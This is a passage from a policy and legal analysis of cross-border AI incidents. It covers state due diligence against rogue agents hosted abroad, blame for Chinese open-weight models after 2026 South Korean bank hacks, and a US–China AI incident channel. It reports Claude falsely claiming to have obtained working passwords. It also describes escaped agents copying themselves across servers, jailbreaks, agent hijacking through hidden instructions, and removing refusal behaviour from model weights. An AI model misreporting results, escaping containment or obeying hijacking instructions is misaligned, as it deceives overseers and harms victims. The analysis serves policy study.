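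The sceptics may also have reasons they don't give. The United States hosts a large share of the world's servers, and foreign criminals often use them. A binding duty would expose the country to many claims.

Coco and de Souza Dias, in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, criticise this debate as "all-or-nothing". They describe a patchwork of existing duties to protect others, which can apply online even if states have never agreed on a cyber-specific rule. UNIDIR's *Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2023) traces norm (c) to the due diligence principle. Much the same expectation is therefore voluntary for some governments and legally binding for others.

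The difference matters most when a state refuses to act. If the duty is binding, the victim may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to pressure the other state to comply. Denmark, Switzerland, the Czech Republic and France all accept this, though France says that a failure of due diligence can never justify armed force. A binding duty would also give victims a stronger claim to help. Governments were no closer to agreement in 2025, when the working group's final report noted only that states had expressed views on due diligence.

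### An invented example: 40 copies in state B

Suppose 40 copies of a rogue agent, running on rented servers in state B, are breaking into hospital booking systems in state A. Nobody knows who released the agent. State A uses the UN directory to send state B the 40 internet addresses and extracts from its logs. State B has a competent response team, and its law allows it to order hosting companies to shut down servers.

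B probably did not know about the agent before the message arrived, and it had no duty to monitor every server. Now it knows enough to investigate and has the capacity to act. The harm is serious, since patients may miss treatment, and most governments that accept a binding duty do not require physical damage for it to apply. Reasonable steps would be to acknowledge the message, check the addresses, have the companies copy the servers' contents and switch the servers off, and tell A what it found.

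How quickly B must do this depends on how fast the agent spreads. If the number of copies doubled every day, there would be 160 copies after two days and 5,120 after a week. Two days of checking might be reasonable for ordinary malware but too slow here. Waiting for a formal request for legal assistance would give the agent more time to spread.

The table changes one fact at a time. Its results are inferred from the national positions that CCDCOE has collected, because no court has decided such a case.

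| Changed fact | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A sends no warning, and the agent is hard to detect | No breach, because B neither knew nor should have known |
| A sends no warning, but the agent uses well-known malware that is easy to detect | A breach on Norway's view if B should have noticed; New Zealand would require actual knowledge |
| A gives no addresses | B still has to investigate but may reasonably take longer |
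| A warns that the copies will arrive tomorrow | Ireland would require reasonable preventive measures; CCDCOE sees no general duty of prevention |
| B has no response team | B has to do what it can, and may ask for help |
| The agent only copies public statistics | Probably too minor for a legal duty, though norm (c) sets no threshold of harm |
| The same servers run B's ambulance service | B may isolate the agent more slowly to keep ambulances running |
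| B stops 37 copies, but three move to state C | No breach if B made a proper effort; it should warn C |

The clearest breach would be for B to reject the message and refuse to investigate. Austria gives almost the same example in its statement, with a ransomware gang instead of an agent, and concludes that the refusal violates due diligence even if the victim cannot prove who was behind the attack.

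### Can a rogue agent commit an internationally wrongful act?

B might have a better excuse in norm (c)'s use of the term "internationally wrongful act", which in international law means conduct that breaches an obligation and that the law attributes to a state. On a literal reading, B should not let another state attack A from B's servers, but the norm does not cover a private hacker with no state behind him, let alone a rogue agent. B could reply to A that the norm did not apply because no state had released the agent.

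The 2021 experts seem to have meant the norm to cover operations by non-state actors too. They advised that a state should not permit "another State or non-State actor" to commit internationally wrongful acts from its territory, and the mention of non-state actors would have little purpose if only states' operations counted. CCDCOE, citing the *Tallinn Manual*, also includes private operations with serious consequences, even though private people generally cannot violate international law. The Dutch government says it could ask another country to shut down servers used in an attack even if no state was responsible.

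Even on this broader reading, a rogue agent fits awkwardly, since "actor" normally means a person or a group. EU Cyber Direct observes that AI autonomy strains norms written for "human-directed conduct". *Corfu Channel* helps with this problem, because Albania had to warn ships about the mines regardless of who had laid them, and the mines needed nobody to direct them. Costa Rica goes further than most states by accepting a separate duty, in the tradition of *Trail Smelter*, to prevent significant cross-border harm even from lawful activity, and it applies this duty to non-physical harm.

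Israel's objection is strongest here. A government can license and inspect a smelter, but it cannot inspect every program that customers run on rented servers, which is a good reason not to blame B for failing to find the agent. The objection is weaker once A has supplied 40 addresses, because B then has about as much control over its data centres as Canada had over the smelter.

The broader reading makes more sense, since the hospitals in state A suffer the same harm whoever released the agent. But a government that does not want to help can defend the literal reading. A could instead rely on norm (h), which does not mention wrongful acts. That norm covers only "malicious" activity against critical infrastructure, though, and B might say that an accident is not malicious. The Global Mechanism could remove both excuses without a treaty if states agreed by consensus that the norms cover harmful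 software even when no person or state is directing it.

### Blaming poor states for incapacity

A country with few engineers might fail to remove the agent despite its best efforts. Most governments that accept a binding duty say they would take limited capacity into account, and the African Union limits the duty to measures that are feasible with the means a state has. But Austria judges states by what one could expect of an average "good government", and it expects each to have a minimum of technical infrastructure and capacity. By that standard, a country that lacked a response team, largely because it was poor, might be in breach before any copy of the agent arrived, and its neighbours could then claim a right to take countermeasures against it.

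Adjusting the duty to each state's capacity avoids that injustice but leaves the agents running. A country that can't remove them would need outside help, as Ethiopia did against smallpox. Offering help would also make it harder for a government to falsely claim incapacity. If B says it cannot remove the agents but turns down every offer without giving a reason, other governments will doubt that capacity is the problem. B might fear spying by A's engineers, so an offer from a neutral country or a security company would be a better test of B's claim.

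Countries with large data centres can usually afford a response team, so a country's inability to stop the harm would matter most if the agents could run on household devices. Google and the FBI failed to clean up BadBox, a botnet of such devices, so even the United States could truthfully say it was unable to stop the harm.

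## Chinese open-weight models: blaming the country where a model was made

Due diligence concerns harm from a state's own territory, but American officials also complain about the models that Chinese companies publish, wherever people run them. On 20 November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese AI models that attackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

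The complaint matters for an outbreak because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Anyone can retrain one to stop refusing harmful requests, then connect it to hacking tools, and the developer cannot recall it. Rogue agents that spread to machines outside any company's control would need a model they could copy onto those machines, and there is a good chance it would be Chinese.

### Maker, adapter, host and victim

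The same incident can involve several countries, each able to do different things about it.

| Country of | What its government can do |
|---|---|
| The company that made the model | Require tests and safeguards before release, and order the company to share what it knows |
| The person who adapted it | Investigate that person and prosecute if the adaptation was a crime |
| The host whose servers run it | Preserve the evidence and switch the servers off |
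| The victim | Repair its systems, block traffic and ask the others for help |

If a person launched the agent, that person may be in yet another country.

It can be hard to decide which country made a model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published versions of its R1 model built on Llama, a model from the American company Meta. A month later Perplexity, another American company, published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions Chinese censors forbid. If a rogue agent ran on either, a government that wanted to blame the country of origin would first have to choose between China and the United States.

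### Bessent's accusation and Beijing's replies

Reuters' account of the interview does not mention any particular cyberattack. Bessent was most likely referring to a series of attacks on South Korean banks that became public seven weeks earlier. He had just returned from a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, and he brought up cyberattacks to explain why the United States needed its lead. Reuters does not report him accusing the Chinese government of ordering or permitting them.

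The US government had made more serious accusations before. In July, Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese model makers (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, a practice called distillation. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless" (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

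China does not seem to have replied publicly to Bessent's remark in November. Its foreign ministry did not immediately answer when Reuters asked about the bank attacks in October. The September accusation was about copying, so even if true, it does not connect Beijing to anyone's use of the models for hacking.

### Which AI the bank hackers used

The South Korean attacks came to light on 30 September 2026. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions. About 25,000 of those people were at Shinhan Bank. The attackers took names, phone numbers, incomes and loan details.

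Early reports described ARTEX as a Chinese AI tool. It is an agent program that looks for weaknesses in computer networks, and it needs a separate model for its reasoning. The user can connect it to Claude, ChatGPT, DeepSeek or others. 정 (2026), in *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구*, reports that a Chinese security engineer published the code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and that ARTEX won a Chinese contest for cyberattack and defence agents in September.

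The security company CrowdStrike found the attacker's servers and published its analysis on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker had left folders of AI session records open to anyone. The table combines details of CrowdStrike's findings from Korea Times journalist Lee's *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026).

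| System | Country of its maker | Role |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | China | Agent tool |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | China | Main model behind ARTEX |
| GLM-5.3, from Zhipu AI | China | Model for some Claude Code sessions |
| Grok 4.6 | United States | Model for some Claude Code sessions |
| Claude Code, from Anthropic | United States | Programming tool that can run other companies' models |

The attacker may also have used Anthropic's Claude model. Reuters reported that he asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data. But some of his Claude Code sessions ran on GLM or Grok, and Bot Mutiny notes that it is unclear which model ran the rest.

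The attacks are also a poor example of the danger of downloadable models. CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably used DeepSeek's model through a reseller of access to AI models. If so, he wasn't running the model himself, and the reseller could have cut him off. DeepSeek could have too if the reseller was passing requests on to DeepSeek's own service rather than running its own copy.

### Whom Seoul blamed

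CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. It based this on the attacker's Chinese-language prompts and use of ARTEX. 김 and 최 (2026) reported in *금융권 해킹 연루 AI 도구, 수백 대 서버서 포착…해커 신원 추적(종합)* that researchers had seen hundreds of servers around the world running ARTEX, so the prompts are the better evidence.

The attacker had also asked for help with a résumé describing a 26-year-old in Maoming, Guangdong province. He had first entered a birth date that would have made him 19. A man who answered a phone number from CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026).

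The South Korean government did not publicly blame China in the first days of the investigation. President Lee Jae Myung said that AI now let people without special skills hack easily, and he promised staff and money to limit the damage. Police would not say whether they were looking for one person or a group. The Financial Supervisory Service, which inspects banks, linked the attacks to internet addresses in at least 12 countries, including Japan and the United States, but police warned that an address does not prove where an attacker is. By 9 October, the police had 43 investigators and were working with other countries to block the servers, according to 서 (2026), in *경찰, 금융권 해킹 수사팀 43명으로 확대…국제공조 수사 본격화*.

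Much of the criticism was aimed at South Korea's own government and banks. The country's top financial regulator admitted that the government's early response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas", and a parliamentary committee summoned the heads of the five largest commercial banks. Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, warned against assuming that China was responsible because the tool was Chinese. He pointed out that anyone in the world can download and modify Chinese models, some of which have weak safeguards (Lee (2026), in *[EXPLAINER] How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*).

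Seoul's restraint was justified because the police had not identified the attacker and one of the models was American. Seoul may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with China, one of its largest trading partners.

ARTEX's developer also responded, by adding a ban on malicious use and then closing the source code, and said he would publish no more versions (The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026)). But by 21 October there were at least 50 copies and variants, five of them in Korean, according to 최 (2026), in *[단독] 원본 막아도 복제·변종 50개 확산…中 AI 해킹도구 '아르텍스' 한국어판까지 등장*. Some were for legitimate security work, and nobody had confirmed a successful attack with any of them. A company that withdrew an open-weight model after an incident would have the same problem with copies.

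### When Chinese hackers used an American model

A year earlier, in November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, an American tool, against technology companies, banks and government agencies.

The operators chose the targets. They told Claude it was working for a security firm on authorised tests and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six decision points in each campaign. Only a few break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery.

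Blame fell mostly on the Chinese operators and partly on Anthropic. A US House committee asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. No government seems to have argued that the United States was responsible because an American company made Claude.

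This case deserves different treatment from an attack with a downloaded Chinese model for two reasons. Anthropic had evidence about who the operators were, so there was little reason to assign blame by where the tool was made. It could also monitor and close their accounts, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do with copies on other people's machines. But this second difference is between closed and open models, whatever country they come from.

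Llama is therefore a fairer comparison. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta replied that its licence forbade military use, but the company could not take the model back. American critics worried about what China had gained, but they did not conclude that the United States would be to blame for what the Chinese army did with it. It is hard to see why China should then be blamed when a criminal uses DeepSeek.

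### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

The best-known official evidence that Chinese models are less safe comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. On 30 September 2025, it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks and ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights on its own servers.

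Two of the results are relevant to blame. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords.

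CAISI also found that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. An attacker who could get past the safeguards would therefore have done better with an American model.

Critics doubted that the evaluation was neutral. President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for such research, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, who publishes versions of open models with the refusals removed, objected that CAISI had found no backdoor, spyware or theft of data. His objection is a fair response to claims that DeepSeek's models spy on their users, but it does not address the findings on jailbreaks and hijacking.

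The more serious problem is that the jailbreak test measured the safeguards as the developer shipped them, and someone who has the weights can remove them. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that refusal in 13 open chat models, some American and some Chinese, depended largely on a single direction in the model's internal activity. When they erased that direction, the models mostly stopped refusing. The gap between 94% and 8% is therefore good evidence about casual misuse but much weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could do with an open model from either country. The models CAISI tested are also old by now, and the bank hacker used a later one.

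### Tracing an agent to its base model

Before anyone can blame the country where a model was made, they have to know which model the agent used. In the Korean case, investigators learned this from the attacker's records. Without such records, they would have to examine the agent, and their chances of identifying the model would depend on whether they could recover its weights.

If investigators could obtain the agent's weights, they would compare them with those of published models. Retraining usually changes weights only slightly, so an adapted model still resembles the original. In 2025 Sally Zhu and colleagues developed statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. Their basic test gives an exact p-value, which is the probability of seeing at least this much resemblance if the models were independent. This lets investigators choose their rate of false alarms. If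 they compare the agent with 1,000 published models and accept a match only when p is below one in a million, the chance of any false match is at most 1,000 × 0.000001, or 0.1%. Someone could disguise the weights, for example by rearranging them. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test to resist this, but it does not give exact p-values.

If investigators could only exchange messages with the agent, they would make more mistakes. Dario Pasquini and colleagues built LLMmap, a tool that identified which of 42 known versions a model was with over 95% accuracy, using as few as eight questions. Adapted models are harder to identify. Ivica Nikolić and colleagues used more than 600 models to test whether they could detect that one model descended from another. Between 5% and 10% of the matches they reported were wrong, and they missed 10% to 20% of the real ones. Their models had at most 4 billion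 parameters, far fewer than the most capable open-weight models. A rogue agent might also ignore the investigators' questions.

Distillation could mislead investigators further. A Chinese model trained on Claude's answers may write like Claude, so a test that identifies models from their conversation could point to the wrong country. Comparing weights should avoid this error, because training on a model's answers does not copy its weights.

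None of these methods identifies who launched the agent, but they could tell defenders which developer to ask for help.

### What Chinese rules require

China regulates AI services more closely than it regulates the release of weights. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider must deal with illegal content and stop users who break the law. If the service could influence public opinion, the provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures exclude developers who offer no such service. They therefore cover DeepSeek's chatbot in China, but on a plain reading they do not cover posting weights on a foreign website for foreigners to download.

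Other rules fill only part of the gap. A technical standard used in the registration process calls for Chinese companies that build a service on someone else's model to choose a registered one, which gives the government some influence over developers. An official safety framework from September 2025 warns that open models can pass on their defects and make harmful models easier to build, but it is voluntary. Chinese criminal law forbids supplying programs made specifically for breaking into computers. Prosecutors could more easily apply this ban to a tool like ARTEX than to a general model, though ARTEX's developer could argue that he wrote it for security testing.

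### Should China answer for its models?

There is a reasonable case that China should bear some responsibility. Anyone who publishes a capable model can foresee that criminals will use it. Chinese regulators have authority over the country's leading developers and already assess chatbots for political content, so the government cannot easily claim that it is unable to require tests for hacking ability too. It has also encouraged companies to publish open models, and it gains influence abroad when foreigners adopt them.

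But under the law of state responsibility, encouraging a company does not amount to directing an attack, and neither does making the tool used in it. The United States rejected any blame for WannaCry even though the NSA had used EternalBlue, a closer connection than anyone has shown between Beijing and the bank hacks. Someone who adapted the model may also have removed the developer's safeguards. A Chinese rule requiring strong refusals would achieve little if users could remove them in an afternoon, so it would be more effective to require developers to test what their models can do and withhold the most dangerous ones.

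American open models carry the same risk. OpenAI has published gpt-oss, and the AI Action Plan encouraged other American companies to release open models. If Washington blames China for every attack with a Chinese model, it should expect Beijing to blame the United States for attacks with American ones. Beijing could also cite the break-ins by American companies' agents in 2026.

It is better to ask each government about what it controlled, which doesn't require treating a model as an extension of the state. Other governments could fairly ask China whether it made DeepSeek test a model before release. If South Korea sent evidence that the bank hacker was in Maoming, China should investigate him, even if he had used only Grok.

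Blaming a model's country of origin could also make an outbreak harder to stop. If the agents ran on a Chinese model, defenders would want its developer to confirm this quickly and explain what makes the model fail. A company that expected sanctions in return would have good reason to consult its lawyers before answering.

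## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

An American official who needed a Chinese developer's help against an outbreak would first have to find someone in Beijing to ask. One route is the UN directory of contact points. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create another, a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Each government's official summary describes the channel in a single sentence, and by early December neither had announced that it was working.

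### From the trade talks to Shenzhen

Bessent proposed the channel to He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, on 20 September. Their talks were mainly about trade, and Bessent called them "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the AI part as the first such dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations. American and Chinese officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but no second round followed.

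On 24 September, hours before he met Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). Xi then called for AI to stay under human control. Late the next day, the White House announced the channel and a regular dialogue on AI, and China's foreign ministry confirmed both on 26 September.

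In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He still described the channel as something the governments had agreed to establish.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Xi asked for more "communication and coordination" on the safety risks of AI, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention the channel. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne reported that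 the AI result Bessent stressed afterwards was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Biden and Xi had agreed on a narrower version in November 2024, covering only the use of nuclear weapons.

Both governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue for November. There is no public sign of a separate meeting, so the Shenzhen summit may have replaced it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

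### "SI incidents" and "AI incidents"

The White House and Chinese texts are nearly identical but use different names for the technology. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term instead of "artificial intelligence". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote "AI" throughout *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

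The difference probably has no practical effect, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But most specialists use the word for systems far more capable than people, so an official who wanted an excuse for staying silent could argue that a small model spreading between television boxes was not superintelligent and fell outside the agreement.

The two governments also seem to have different dangers in mind. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI (Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)), which suggests people using AI to do harm. Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving either country's models. His description fits an escaped agent better, but it can be applied only if somebody knows whose model it is. If an unknown person retrained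 a Chinese open-weight model and released it from a server in Ohio, each government could reasonably expect the other to send the warning.

### What neither government has said

The day after the announcement, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found that this was still unclear, and that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning.

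Governments have answered these questions for nuclear accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war in 1971 and opened nuclear risk reduction centres in 1988. The United States and China both belong to the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster.

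| Question | Public statements on the AI channel | Nuclear precedent |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a warning? | A "serious" incident, undefined | 1971: any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could detonate a nuclear weapon |
| Who staffs the line? | Nothing | 1988: a centre in each capital, open around the clock |
| How fast must a government act? | Bessent expects prompt warnings; nothing on replies | 1971: it must notify the other "immediately" |
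| What follows a warning? | Nothing | 1986: the sender answers requests for more information where practicable |

Staffing the channel is difficult because the US Treasury negotiated it, but cybersecurity agencies and the developers would have most of the facts about an incident. According to the Chinese summary, there will also be a separate memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces. Officials would need to know in advance which line to use if an agent got into a military network.

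Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that these gaps are dangerous. According to EconoTimes, he thinks that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one government could mistake a technical event for an attack.

This worry is reasonable, although governments have usually reacted slowly to cyberattacks. The United States took seven months to blame North Korea for WannaCry, long enough to correct most first impressions. In peacetime, a mistaken suspicion would more likely stop technical cooperation than start a war. But in a confrontation over Taiwan, an American agent moving through a Chinese port's computers could look like preparation for a blockade, and Chinese commanders might have only hours to decide what it was.

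### Moscow answered, Beijing often did not

Some commentators have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The original was a text link between Washington and Moscow, set up because messages had moved too slowly during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. One of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took almost 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in readable form. The link opened on 30 August 1963, and its operators sent each other test messages every hour.

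After an accident, a government can use such a line to explain its military movements, as the United States did in June 1967. During the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, apparently in error. President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the ship and used the line to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate. Soviet officers watching the planes might otherwise have thought the United States was entering the war.

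American calls to China have gone less well. On 1 April 2001 a US surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials, who would not take his calls. On 4 February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

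The two presidents had had a direct line since 1998 and the defence ministries since 2008, so better equipment would not have helped. Chinese officials are usually reluctant to speak before their leaders have settled on a position, and some have compared crisis lines to seat belts, saying the lines encourage Americans to operate dangerously close to China.

Chinese officials might find an AI warning easier to accept than the American approaches in 2001 and 2023, when the Americans wanted to discuss a confrontation in which China felt wronged. If an American agent had escaped, the United States would be providing useful facts, which Chinese officials could read without having to reply. Johnson's message to Moscow about the *Liberty* would likewise have served much of its purpose even without a reply. But containing the agent requires a reply, because the sender has to know whether anyone has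 switched off the machines running it.

The nearest precedent is a hotline on cybercrime that Obama and Xi agreed to in September 2015, along with a promise of timely responses to requests for help. Ministers from the two countries met three times before Obama left office. The talks resumed once in 2017, under a different name, and then lapsed. The AI channel could easily lapse too, since it also depends heavily on the interest of two leaders.

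The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, wants officials to talk often enough that an emergency call is not their first. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for "a habit of talking". Regular contact would show both sides who was on the other end and how that person normally worded things, though it would not have forced Beijing to pick up the phone in 2001. A monthly exchange about minor incidents would also test the line, as the hourly messages between Washington and Moscow did.

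### An invented alert: 30 servers in Shanghai

Suppose an agent escapes from a test at an American company and copies its model to 200 rented servers, 30 of them in Shanghai. From there it starts looking for a way into a Chinese port's computers. The company informs the US government, which has to decide what to tell China.

| Part of the warning | What China could do with it | What the United States would reveal |
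|---|---|---|
| An American agent has escaped by accident | Treat the intrusion as a fault and not as an attack | That a leading company failed to contain its agent |
| The 30 addresses in Shanghai | Switch off the servers | Where to find a copy of a valuable American model |
| The software flaw the agent uses | Fix the port's computers | A way into American computers that still have the flaw |
| Inputs that make the agent stop | Disable copies it has not yet found | How to disrupt the same model when Americans use it |

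The addresses are the most difficult part of the warning. American agencies already accuse Chinese companies of copying American models, and here a complete copy would be on a Chinese server. Washington could ask Beijing to wipe the machines but could hardly check that nobody had kept a copy. It might be tempted to leave the addresses out, which would make the warning nearly useless for containment. It might also be tempted to delete the copies secretly, but if China noticed, the deletion would look like the kind of attack the warning was meant to rule out.

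Sending the addresses would probably still be the better choice. The model would already be in Shanghai, where the cloud company could find it without American help, and every day of silence would give the agent more time to spread.

If the companies were reversed, a Chinese developer using an open-weight model would have no secret parameters to protect, so China could freely give the addresses of infected American servers. China's main fear would be blame, because the warning would give evidence to officials in Washington who already call Chinese models dangerous. But an early warning would also help show that the escape was an accident.

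Whether a warning makes a misunderstanding less likely depends on how likely the other government is to find the agent anyway. In the example of the American escape, suppose that China would disbelieve a warning and suspect an attack 10% of the time. Suppose also that if China discovered the agent without a warning, it would suspect an attack half the time. Silence is then riskier than a warning only if the chance of discovery is above 20%. If that chance were 10%, silence would carry a 5% risk of a misunderstanding, compared with 10% for a warning.

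These numbers are invented, and they leave out the largest benefit of warning, which is that China could remove the agent. Still, they show why a government might keep quiet. Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion only when OpenAI reported it, so an official could reasonably bet that a small intrusion would stay hidden. The numbers also support regular contact between officials. If officials who knew each other well disbelieved only 2% of warnings, warning would be safer whenever the chance of discovery was above 4%.

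The governments could start with less sensitive material. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggested limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details. A description of how an agent behaves on a network would qualify, as would the addresses of servers in other countries, because China would learn little from them beyond which servers to block.

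### Chip controls and the trade truce

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rule also covers chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

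The meeting went ahead in a friendly tone, so both leaders evidently kept the two subjects apart that week, but they may not always manage it. In August 2022, China cancelled military talks with the United States and suspended climate talks because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The AI dialogue is particularly exposed to trade disputes because it began inside the trade consultations. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

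The chip rule could also discourage warnings directly. If a Chinese company's agent escaped from a rented data centre in Malaysia, Washington would learn from an honest report where the company was getting its computing power. The company might then lose access to those chips, so it would have a strong reason not to tell even its own government. The United States could reduce this problem by promising not to use incident reports to enforce export controls. Aviation regulators offer similar protection to pilots who report their own mistakes. Members of Congress who want tighter controls would probably oppose such a promise, and some companies might abuse it.

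Supporters could reply that the controls help with containment, because fewer advanced chips in China would mean fewer machines there that could host the most capable agents. That is true for large models but not for small ones, and the United States would still need China's cooperation to contain agents on the remaining machines.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

In the invented alert, up to 170 of the servers could be in countries that have no part in the US–China channel. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use among the compact's subjects.

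The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, so a compact could reach countries that the cybercrime treaties have not brought together. But the group works by consensus and its declarations aren't legally binding. Trump had already rejected any global scheme to control AI, and BigGo Finance reports that he spoke against strong regulation again on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. He would probably resist independent checks on American companies. Human control should be easier to agree on, since he has already accepted a version of it for military decisions.

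China looks more willing, at least in public. Xi called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control, which was close to Burnham's wording. However, China's foreign ministry said in September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, while also welcoming talks with the United States (Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026)).

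Incident disclosure may be the best place for Britain to start, because the United States and China have already promised it to each other. Britain could ask them to copy their warnings to any other country where the AI agent involved was running. Each government would then probably include less detail in its warnings, but countries such as Singapore or Germany would at least know which servers to switch off.
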